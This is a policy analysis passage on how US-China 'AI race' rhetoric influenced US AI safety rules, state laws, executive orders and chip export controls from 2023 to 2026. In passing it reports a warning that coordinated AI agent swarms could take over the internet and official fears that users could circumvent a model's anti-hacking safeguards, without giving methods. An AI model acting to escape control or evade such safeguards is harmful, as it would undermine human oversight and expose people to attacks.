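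Government policy has been just as mixed. The cover of the July 2025 AI Action Plan read "Winning the Race." Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) describes how the administration let Nvidia resume selling H20 chips to China that summer, which annoyed Washington's national security experts. The administration later allowed sales of the more powerful H200 under some conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the American government has not consistently acted as if it were in a race.

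But Amodei and Sacks could both be sincere, because they mean different things by winning. Selling chips to a rival is reckless if the first country to build AGI gains a lasting advantage, but refusing to sell loses customers if the winner is the country whose technology everyone uses. Sacks described victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", and Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as "a distraction". The choice between these two policies depends much more on beliefs about how soon AGI will come and how quickly Huawei can replace Nvidia than on fear of China.

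In *Arms Race or Innovation Race?* (*Geopolitics*, 2025), Schmid, Lambach, Diehl and Reuter examined 34 government strategy papers from China, the United States and the European Union. They looked for four features that distinguish an arms race from what they call a geopolitical innovation race, in which countries compete for technological supremacy and cooperate at the same time. Schmid, Diehl and Reuter summarized the results in German in *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“* (2025).

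- Payoffs: in an arms race one side's gain is the other's loss. The strategies switched between this view and the hope of shared gains, with the United States stressing leadership and the EU more often stressing cooperation.
- Actors: in an arms race each state acts as a single unit. The strategies described networks of companies, universities and agencies. China's gave the state the leading role, while America's praised the free market.
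- Motives: security dominates an arms race. All three governments mixed it with economic growth and status.
- The technology: in an arms race AI would have to be a weapon. One Chinese document does mention "killer bee" weapons, and American ones mention military uses, but the strategies mostly treated AI as a key technology for the whole economy. The researchers think governments keep its meaning vague on purpose.

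A government that has not defined what it is competing for can present almost any policy as a way to win it. The study also found that, early on, American papers stressed removing barriers to innovation while European ones stressed regulation and liability, although all three governments saw themselves as competing. So competition alone did not lead governments to the same view of regulation.

These findings describe an earlier period, since the strategy papers that the German summary cites date from 2017 to 2021, before ChatGPT and the main American chip controls. The summary cites the Chinese papers in English translation. Schmid and her co-authors add that American companies and the state have become more closely tied since 2025. One of their American sources is the 2021 report of the National Security Commission on AI. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired the commission, and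 Transformer describes it as full of industry insiders, so even an official strategy can contain the industry's view of China.

### A lobbying tool, a sincere belief or both

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that the story of a race for global dominance began as "a fiction" and largely remains one. He argued that many of its promoters gain investment, lighter rules or influence from it. The table above fits this argument well, since every company's idea for beating China would also help its own business.

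The strongest single piece of evidence that the race argument is used as a sales tactic is a story from 2017, which Liu takes from the New Yorker. Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that OpenAI would need billions of dollars from the government to match it. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". This is one official's opinion, but the official was better placed than most people to know whether the Chinese project existed.

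There is also good evidence that people who make the race argument believe it, particularly officials. Axios reporters wrote in January 2025 that every background conversation they had with Biden's senior officials "came back to China", whatever those officials said in public. Officials can use background conversations to influence the news, so this is weaker evidence than a private memo. But the Biden administration's chip controls cost Nvidia, one of the country's most valuable companies, a large market. A government that was only using China as an excuse to help American companies would be very unlikely to have begun with those controls. Some of the people behind them had also worried about advanced AI before they had any power over it. Jason Matheny, for example, had studied existential risk at Oxford.

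Politicians who want more regulation also talk about the race, which makes the language look much less like a tactic than it would if only opponents of rules used it. When DeepSeek released R1, Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, told colleagues that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment", according to Liu and Widder's *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged* (2026). Abiri reports that at a Senate hearing in May 2025, Ted Cruz said America had to beat China, and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China". Altman, testifying at the same hearing, asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

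For many people who make the race argument, self-interest and belief are probably impossible to separate. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German foundation close to the liberal Free Democrats, points out that security hawks and large technology companies can want the same light rules without conspiring. Leopold Aschenbrenner published his case for racing in 2024 and soon afterwards launched a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centers. He may have invested because he believed his argument, but he now also earns money if others act on it. Several of Trump's appointees came from the companies and investors that make the argument, so they already knew the industry's views. Krishnan had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had been a managing director at Scale AI.

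Companies seem most likely to be using the race argument as a tactic when they oppose a particular bill. The argument seems most sincere coming from the Biden officials who restricted chip exports at some cost to American business. The Trump administration's motives are harder to judge, because the policies it thinks will win the race usually also serve its supporters' interests.

The researchers have views and funders too. Ó hÉigeartaigh had warned about race rhetoric since 2018, and argued in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* that American companies were racing mainly against each other. Hashim edits Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks. The foundation also funds the center where Liu is a resident journalist. Someone who worries about such risks has a reason to discredit an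 argument against safety rules. But Liu's reporting does not flatter the foundation. Liu also discloses that it funded RAND and another think tank, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and names both among the groups that seem to have shaped Biden's policy of containing China.

The studies also overlap, since both Schmid's group and McInerney build on Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2018 work. McInerney collected her articles for the AI Now Institute's timeline of the race argument, and the German foundation Stiftung Mercator funded her study. Agreement among these critics therefore counts for less than agreement among researchers who had started separately or set out to defend the argument.

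### What officials would have done otherwise

None of these documents shows what a government would have decided if nobody had mentioned China, though the dates occasionally rule out a possible cause. David Sacks said that DeepSeek's R1 proved Trump right to revoke Biden's executive order on AI. Trump revoked the order on the day DeepSeek released the model, before Washington had reacted to it, so his officials used R1 to justify a decision he had already made. General fear of China could still have contributed, as could a wish to undo Biden's work or please donors. Technology companies and their leaders gave generously to Trump's inauguration fund, which raised a record $239 million.

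Officials' statements also don't reliably predict what they will do next. In spring 2026 Scott Bessent wrote in a post that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". But by November he was announcing that Washington and Beijing would share methods for testing advanced models.

The rhetoric may also affect policy in China. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for "global dominance". A Chinese participant said this made it very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. The remark suggests that the race argument could weaken safety policy abroad even when the person making it only wants to defeat a bill at home. However, it is a single remark, and Beijing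 did not abandon its own rules on generative AI.

Samm Sacks also described an "open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". But Congress did not enact the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, even though its supporters invoked China and had a sympathetic White House and a great deal of money. Researchers would need to compare similar bills whose supporters did and did not use the argument, or find legislators who changed their votes and can explain why, to learn how much difference it makes. Decisions on which security agencies and the richest companies disagree are also informative, because a government then has to choose between fear of losing the race and commercial interest.

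## Case study: safety regulation in the United States, 2023–2026

On May 21, 2026, Donald Trump postponed signing an order on testing AI models, telling reporters it might get in the way of America's lead over China. Twelve days later he signed a nearly identical one. American officials mentioned China in most of their major decisions on AI safety from 2023 to 2026, but party promises, lobbying and disputes between agencies often explain those decisions at least as well as rivalry with China does. Two states also passed safety laws despite the argument that regulation would hurt the United States in an AI race.

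### Biden's order and its repeal

President Joe Biden's order of October 30, 2023 used a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which special rules apply to a model. A company training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, its protection of the model's weights and the results of its safety tests. The order gave the government no power to block a release. Biden took his authority from the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for directing industry in the interest of national defense.

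Biden's 2023 executive order on AI cites fraud, discrimination, disinformation, job losses and national security as reasons to act, and it also promises to keep the United States in the lead. Less than two weeks earlier, his administration had tightened its limits on selling AI chips to China. So Biden's officials feared China and still put new duties on American developers. The more obvious cause of the order is alarm at what ChatGPT and its successors could do, though Democrats' greater willingness to regulate companies also helped.

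Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day in office, January 20, 2025, along with dozens of Biden's orders unrelated to AI. His replacement order, three days later, made American dominance the goal and also called for AI free of "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Trump had promised the repeal in December 2023, more than a year before DeepSeek's R1 model alarmed Washington. The Republican platform of July 2024 repeated the promise on the grounds that Biden's order hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". That passage does not mention China. Party ideology explains the repeal well enough without rivalry with China.

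The repeal ended the reporting duty but left the government's testing office in place. The Commerce Department had set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and in August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models. In June 2025 the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to assess the AI of foreign adversaries as well as American models. Rivalry may have helped the office survive, because a Republican administration could more easily defend comparing American and Chinese models than promoting "safety", a word it associated with Biden.

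### The SB 1047 veto

California's SB 1047, introduced by state senator Scott Wiener, used the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations as Biden's order but covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have gone much further than the order by requiring developers to have a written safety plan, a way to shut a model down and a yearly outside audit. The state's attorney general could also have sued them over serious harm. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

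Newsom did not mention China in his veto message, although the bill's opponents had cited the threat from China in their campaign against it. He objected that the bill covered the largest models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, while smaller models might prove just as dangerous. This is a reasonable criticism of compute thresholds, but Newsom did not propose covering the smaller models instead.

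The best alternative explanation for the veto is that Newsom wanted to protect local business. He noted in his veto message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and a governor has more reason to worry about those companies moving to Texas than about competition from Chinese laboratories. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, as did Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, who represents San Francisco. But Anthropic concluded after some amendments that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, so no decision would have satisfied the whole industry.

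### The ten-year ban on state AI laws

The House of Representatives passed the moratorium on May 22, 2025, as part of a tax and spending bill of more than a thousand pages. The moratorium would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing most laws on AI models and automated decisions. Supporters argued that companies should not have to follow fifty sets of rules, and that China would gain if they did.

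The House vote is poor evidence for either argument. The moratorium was part of the president's budget bill, which passed by a single vote, and a Republican who disliked the moratorium could have stopped it only by defeating the whole bill. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia, said afterwards that she had not known the bill contained it.

In the Senate, Ted Cruz rewrote the proposed ban on state AI regulation so that states that violated it would lose access to a federal broadband fund. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices, negotiated the ban down to five years. She then abandoned the compromise because she feared it would still leave children and artists unprotected. On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban.

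The count exaggerates the opposition, because the supporters had given up by then and Cruz voted to remove his own provision. But the measure was in trouble well before the vote, and much of the opposition came from Republicans, including seventeen governors who had written against it. Blackburn is one of the Senate's harsher critics of Beijing, so a lack of concern about China cannot explain her vote. She and the governors cared more about particular state laws and states' right to pass them.

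### The AI Action Plan

The White House published its Action Plan three weeks later, on July 23, 2025, and presented nearly everything in it as a way of winning the race. The plan recommended that federal agencies consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI funding, a weaker version of the provision the Senate had just removed. But it also said that Washington should not interfere with "prudent" state laws.

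Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, describes the plan as a blueprint for faster innovation with less federal scrutiny. That description fits most of the plan, but the plan also directed CAISI to test frontier models for national-security risks and called for tighter screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which someone could use to make a biological weapon. The companies that had submitted requests that spring got much of what they wanted on data centers and regulation, so their lobbying can explain much of the loosening. It explains the DNA screening less well, which fits a concern with enemies and terrorists.

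### California tries again

Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener's second bill, exactly a year after he vetoed the first. Between the veto and the signing, DeepSeek released R1, Trump made AI dominance national policy, and the House voted to stop states from enforcing laws like SB 53. If fear of China had decided whether California regulated AI, the second bill should have been less likely to become law than the first.

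SB 53 met less opposition because Wiener had made it much milder. He dropped the vetoed bill's audits, shutdown requirement and special liability for harm, and followed the advice of an expert group that Newsom had appointed after the veto. Anthropic endorsed the new bill. New York's legislature had passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after getting it rewritten to resemble California's law.

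| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as agreed at signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Vetoed, September 2024 | Signed, September 2025 | Signed, December 2025 |
| Main duties | Safety plan, shutdown ability, yearly outside audit | Published safety plan, protection for whistleblowers | Published safety plan |
| Reporting a serious incident | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Within 72 hours |
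| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

A $1 million fine is small for a company that spends billions on training, so these laws depend mostly on publicity and companies' wish to avoid scandal. They still count as safety regulation because a state can fine a developer for false or missing reports.

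The difference between the bills probably reflects bargaining with the industry more than any change in attitudes toward China. Both governors ended up with rules that the largest developers could accept. The version of RAISE that the legislature passed allowed fines of up to $30 million and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of disaster. Hochul's rewrite removed both provisions. Matching California's law also addressed the complaint that companies would face different rules in every state.

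### The December 2025 order

Congress had refused to preempt state AI laws, and in autumn 2025 House Republicans failed to find a way to do it through the annual defense bill. On December 11, 2025, Trump tried to do it by executive order. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and told the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome and withhold some broadband money from the states that had them. The national standard he wanted Congress to pass would leave several kinds of state law in place, including laws on child safety, which had been one of Blackburn's concerns.

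This order uses the race argument more plainly than any other federal text of the period. It describes a race with adversaries "for supremacy" and says American companies must be free of cumbersome regulation to win. But its main example of a bad law, a Colorado act against discrimination by algorithms, has little to do with China. The order says such rules may force AI models to give false answers in order to treat groups alike, which is a familiar Republican complaint about liberal ideas in technology.

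The timing is also evidence against rivalry as the main cause. Lawfare's *Rapid Response on the AI Preemption Executive Order* discusses the order together with a decision made the same week to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China. An administration worried mainly about China catching up would have been unlikely to treat a Colorado anti-discrimination law as an obstacle to remove while relaxing the limits on chips. The two decisions make more sense as favors to business, or as the work of people who thought winning meant selling American technology everywhere.

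A president cannot repeal a state law, only ask courts to strike it down or make it expensive for the state to keep. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week after the order, and SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026.

### Mythos and the order Trump put off

In spring 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos created new pressure for federal rules. It was so good at finding flaws in software that the company restricted its release, fearing that hackers would use it to attack banks and power grids. In April the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the chair of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, summoned Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting about the danger (Binkley and O'Brien, *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*, 2026). On April 30, according to the law firm Jones Walker, the administration stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access to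 the model, in effect licensing it without a licensing law.

They spent the following weeks drafting an order to formalize this. Under the draft, companies could choose to show their most advanced models to security agencies up to 90 days before release, so that the government and selected partners could find and fix flaws. The draft expressly ruled out a mandatory license. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, call it about as modest an intervention as the government could put in writing. Anthropic and OpenAI both favored it.

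- Early in the week of May 18, David Sacks, who had left the White House in March, attended official briefings on the order and reportedly said that he would not oppose it.
- On May 20 the White House invited the heads of the large AI companies to a signing ceremony the next day.
- On the morning of May 21 Sacks telephoned Trump. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies both build advanced models, made similar calls.
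- About three hours before the ceremony, with some of the guests already in the air, the White House called it off.
- On June 2 Trump signed the order.

Sacks gave Trump several reasons, according to press accounts collected by Frazier and Rozenshtein and in Kahn's *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (2026). He feared that voluntary tests would become a license in practice, that a later administration would make them compulsory, and that the delays would give China the lead. Only the last reason is about China, and it is the one Trump repeated in public. Nextgov/FCW's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) has a fuller version of his remarks, in which he added, "I really thought that could have been a blocker."

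People close to the decision gave other explanations. One source told reporters that Trump "just hates regulation". Some of Nextgov/FCW's sources said that several chief executives could not attend, which might explain a new date but hardly explains Trump's complaint about the text. The administration was also divided. Kahn reports that the Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies fought over who would test the models, and that Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, publicly rebuked his economic adviser, Kevin Hassett, after Hassett compared the plan to drug approval.

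Sacks's call very probably caused the delay, since it came the same morning and nobody else seems to have expected a cancellation. Trump's remark shows that he had heard the China argument. It is weaker evidence that the argument persuaded him, because China would have been the most presentable reason to give even if he disliked the order for other reasons.

### What Trump signed in June

Pompilio (2026) notes in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* that the signed text is "nearly identical" to the leaked draft. In *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, Lennett (2026) found one substantive change, that the government may have a model for up to 30 days rather than the draft's 90. The lobbying firm BGR reports in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that some in the industry had wanted 14 days, and that the signed order adds the Secretary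 of Commerce to the officials to consult.

The cut matters because a full 90-day wait would have used up about three-quarters of the four-month average lead over open models, many of them Chinese, while a 30-day wait uses up a quarter. This is the best case for the race argument, but it assumes that a company would otherwise have released its model at once, and Anthropic had held Mythos back without any order. On a more practical level, Frazier and Rozenshtein worry that CAISI might not have the staff to test every new model, since six had come out in one recent three-month period.

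The full text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which the Federal Register published on June 5, does not mention China by name. The opening repeats that the United States leads because "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The stated purposes are to protect computer systems, keep adversaries from stealing American technology and develop AI capabilities. The White House summary, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, adds the aim of remaining the global leader.

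Trump's order covers models based on their hacking ability, whereas Biden's threshold was the number of operations used to train a model. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic intelligence service, decides which models are "covered" using classified tests, so nobody outside the government can check where the line is. A small model that is good at breaking into computers could fall under the order, which partly answers Newsom's objection to SB 1047. A large model that could help someone make a biological virus would not, unless it was also good at hacking.

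Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, saw the order as a fundamental change from a hands-off policy, while Senator Bernie Sanders said that it "does almost nothing to protect Americans". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, considered the word "voluntary" a fiction and called the order a win for the military-industrial complex. Cameron is right that the policy has become less hands-off, but the order is still weaker than Biden's, which made reporting compulsory for the largest models.

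Thierer's suspicion looked more plausible two weeks later, in mid-June, when the administration barred Anthropic's new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because officials feared that users could get around the safeguards against hacking. Garekar explains that the administration had to use export-control law because no American law dealt with the safety of AI models. The Commerce Department lifted the limits on June 30 after a security review, as Miller reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). In *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026), Kelley and DiMolfetta expected both models to return to their users.

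Here the government took the country's most capable models off the market for two weeks, contrary to the race argument. One likely reason is fear of foreign hackers and spies, including China's. Another is the administration's poor relations with Anthropic. It was in a separate dispute with the company over its role as a government supplier, and in October 2025 Sacks had accused Anthropic of seeking regulation through "fearmongering". Kahn points out that in May the government had not given OpenAI's GPT-5.5 the same scrutiny as Mythos, although the two models were almost equally capable. If security had been the only concern, the government should have treated the two companies similarly.

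### September 2026: a refusal and an accord

On September 12 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to coordinate swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet. He asked the industry to slow down together under outside scrutiny, and he wanted democratic governments to agree on standards and negotiate with China. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him, and Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella indicated that they agreed.

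Trump refused the next day. Asked in Ireland whether the industry should slow down or face regulation, he said that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to stay ahead "because whoever wins AI wins", according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). He said some guardrails were possible but named none. He also wrote that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*.

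Lobbying explains this refusal less well than the earlier decisions, because most of the leading developers were now asking for restraint. But Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells chips to all of them, called the risks overblown, and Trump phoned him while he was on stage at a conference to say the whole thing was a hoax. Sacks told the companies to slow down on their own if they were frightened, and suspected them of wanting protection from lawsuits and newer competitors.

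The word "hoax" also weakens the case that rivalry explains Trump's position. Someone who thinks AI poses no serious danger has no reason to accept safety rules, even without a rival like China. Trump also had the economy to consider, because spending on data centers had been lifting growth and share prices. His claim to be "leading by a lot" further weakens the case for rivalry. In Armstrong's model, a leader that far ahead would take more precautions. Trump instead treated the lead as a reason to do nothing, saying after the talks with Xi Jinping, "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading."

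On September 29, Trump signed a voluntary accord at the White House with Musk and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the main steps as internal controls, an independent auditor to check whether the controls work, and a committee of each company's board to read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and spoke of a committee of about ten people to oversee it. He told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

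Several of the companies were already doing some of this. One sentence in the accord suggests that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time, which Trump would not have accepted in May. The rivalry with China had not eased since then, but the midterm elections were five weeks away, and voters of both parties were angry about data centers and nervous about AI. The White House presented the meeting as an answer to those fears. Domestic politics therefore seems to explain why there was an accord, and the race argument may partly explain why it was not binding. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center objected that only liability, regulation and a change in the "race dynamics" between developers would reduce the risks.

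The administration had circulated a draft order for a somewhat firmer arrangement, a self-regulatory organization for the makers of the most advanced models, but the plan stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. In finance, brokers must belong to such an organization, which can fine them.

### Congress before and after the midterms

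In 2026 Congress considered shorter versions of the moratorium. On June 4 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would override state AI laws for three years and, in exchange, write existing federal programs into law (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). The proposed period had fallen from ten years to five and then to three. The House had offered nothing in exchange for the moratorium in 2025.

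The draft still drew opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups, although the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* described it as the best chance yet for significant federal action. Dislike of conflicting state laws is a good enough explanation for the bipartisan draft. A Democrat from Massachusetts has no obvious reason to help Trump's donors, and a single national rule appeals both to people who want strict regulation and to people who want little. Other members of Congress continued to argue that the United States was in an AI race. In July, Brian Babin, a Republican congressman from Texas, wrote in *Trump sees the China threat* (2026) that the country had to do whatever it took to win.

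After Amodei's warning, some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the September recess until Congress had passed safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. Johnson agreed that AI needed "some guardrails" but did not want to lose the American edge over China, which he called a national security threat. He proposed a meeting with industry leaders, and the members went home to campaign. Garekar lists several ideas in circulation, including measures against AI-assisted biological and nuclear attacks and a ban on superintelligent AI, but none had firm plans behind it.

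The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects state laws to keep differing but thinks the new Congress could bring a federal standard, tougher oversight and closer ties with Europe. Trump can still veto any bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

The change of majority will test whether party ideology or fear of China has done more to block a federal testing bill, since China will be as strong in February as it was in October. If the bill suddenly makes progress, ideology was probably the larger obstacle. If Democratic leaders let it lapse and cite China, as some already do when they talk about AI, the race argument has more influence in Congress than the record so far suggests.

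### Where rivalry made a difference

The most plausible case of rivalry changing an outcome is from May 2026. Without the China argument, Sacks would have had a weaker case to put to Trump that morning, and the government might now have up to 90 days with a new model instead of 30. This is uncertain, because the companies that wanted a shorter wait would have pressed for it anyway for commercial reasons. The race argument may also have kept the September accord from becoming a binding rule, although Trump's belief that the danger was a hoax would have been enough to prevent that.

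Fear of foreign enemies did at least as much to increase oversight. It gave CAISI a purpose that Republicans could support, brought the NSA into model testing and motivated the limits on Mythos. Fear of criminal hackers also contributed, so rivalry between states does not fully explain the increase.

Rivalry with China influenced Trump's justifications more than his decisions when he repealed Biden's AI order and signed an order against state AI laws. He had promised the repeal for partisan reasons, and he signed the order against state laws in the same week that he loosened limits on chip exports to China. The veto of SB 1047 is even weaker evidence that rivalry shaped regulation, because Newsom did not cite competition with China even though others had already used that argument against the bill.

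The argument failed to stop states from regulating AI. Senator Ted Cruz could not get the moratorium on state AI laws through a Republican Senate, and California and New York both passed laws while federal officials were telling them that such laws helped China. Governors answer to local voters and are not responsible for national security, so fear of a foreign rival may sway them less than it sways members of Congress.

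These cases leave out bills that were never proposed. A senator who expects colleagues to raise competition with China may never propose mandatory tests, which would leave no vote, veto or telephone call to study. Congress passed no safety law for frontier models under either president, and rivalry might be a major reason. But Congress has also failed for many years to pass a general privacy law, and rivalry with China was not the main obstacle to that.

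## Case studies: chip export controls and rules for military AI

On November 15, 2026, the US Commerce Department released a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting large amounts of advanced American computing power in other countries. The department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS 2026), said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the work and written the text. Six days later, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons but left open whether the rules would be binding. Security officials have far more say over chips and weapons than over civilian safety laws, so the influence of rivalry should be easiest to see in these two fields.

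### How the chip limits work

The first broad limits, from October 2022, covered chips that exceeded thresholds for both processing power and the speed at which they exchange data with other chips. *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that these limits were based on the assumption that AI capability depends on how powerful each chip is and how many a developer can connect. The Biden administration called its approach "small yard, high fence", meaning strict limits on the most advanced chips and free trade in the rest.

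BIS measures processing power as total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800, above the 2022 limit of 4,800. But a chip needed a license only if it also exceeded a limit on the speed of its connections to other chips, so Nvidia slowed those connections on its best chips and sold the modified version to China as the H800.

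In October 2023 BIS closed this gap by replacing its limit on connection speed with one on performance density, according to Mondaq. Density is processing power divided by the chip's area, and limiting it stops a manufacturer from selling several small chips in place of one large one. Sellers of chips just below the limits had to notify the government before selling them. A companion rule extended the limits on chipmaking equipment to 21 more countries under an American arms embargo, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.

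A license requirement can still allow some exports. Under a "presumption of denial", officials refuse almost every application, while under case-by-case review they may approve applications with conditions. The government can therefore allow or block sales to China by changing how it reviews applications, without changing the performance limits. The controls also depend on where a buyer is headquartered, and since November 2023 a seller has needed a license to supply a Chinese company's subsidiary anywhere in the world.

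### Reversals in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required export licenses for advanced chips worldwide and for the weights of some models. Countries and companies that accepted security conditions would have had easier access, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

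The administration had blocked sales of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip designed to comply with the Biden-era limits. It is still very useful for running models, as opposed to training them. Phenomenal World credits Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, with persuading Trump to drop the ban that summer. Huang argued that America was better off if China depended on American chips. In a letter to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, security experts and former officials from Trump's first term called dropping the ban "a strategic misstep".

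Lutnick had already told CNBC in mid-July that he wanted Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". His remark angered Chinese officials, who told companies not to buy the H20. A few weeks later, China's internet regulator banned purchases of all Nvidia chips.

On December 2, 2025, Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, urged senators not to allow sales of the more powerful H200 chip (Chhabra (2025), *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*). Trump allowed them that month. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* reports that from January 15, 2026, BIS reviewed applications to export such chips case by case if the seller showed there were enough for American buyers, had an American laboratory test the chips, and guarded against remote use by others. Around the same time, the House of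 Representatives passed a bill to limit remote access to chips. *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, concluded that Washington was sending mixed signals.

Dropping the Diffusion Rule had also left sellers unsure whether the 2023 license requirement for Chinese subsidiaries still applied. BIS confirmed on May 31, 2026, that it did, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that by then Chinese AI companies might already have bought Nvidia's top Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia.

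Fear of China explains why the controls exist, but it explains the reversals much less well, because the threat from China did not disappear in December 2025 and return in November 2026. Nvidia's lobbying, trade talks with Beijing and different ideas of what winning the AI race means better explain the timing.

### The rule of November 2026

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, deals with computing power that Chinese companies use through the cloud. Anyone who sends advanced chips to a data center now needs a license if they know the center will supply "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another embargoed country. Officials review license applications case by case.

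Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that "significant" means more than 12 million TPP, in one data center or across several that work as a single system. This equals about 760 H100s, less than 1 percent of the estimated capacity of Huawei's site at Horinger. At 40 percent of their top speed, 760 H100s would take more than ten years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Biden's safety order. The limit is therefore low enough to stop anyone from training a frontier model at a single site. A company might stay below it by splitting its rentals among unconnected data centers, but that would help much more with running models than with training them.

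The rule has several other parts.

- A data center that already serves Chinese customers above the limit has 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license, or it may lose access to American chips.
- Sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a license because of the risk of smuggling, unless the buyer belongs to an American company.
- Systems that recommend products or videos are exempt, since BIS does not consider them a comparable security threat.
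- Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or tighter chip controls themselves.
- The Diffusion Rule formally disappears, and with it the license requirement for model weights.

The license requirement covers the chips but not remote access to them, perhaps partly because BIS has long been unsure how far its legal powers extend to cloud computing. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* describes the House bill as an attempt to fill this gap by letting BIS regulate remote access directly.

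BIS justifies the rule on the grounds that China's military and spies could use advanced AI for purposes such as developing weapons of mass destruction and disrupting computer networks. BIS also had a domestic reason to act. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the rule could help the department answer its critics, and Morrison Foerster's lawyers mention predictions of close scrutiny from Congress.

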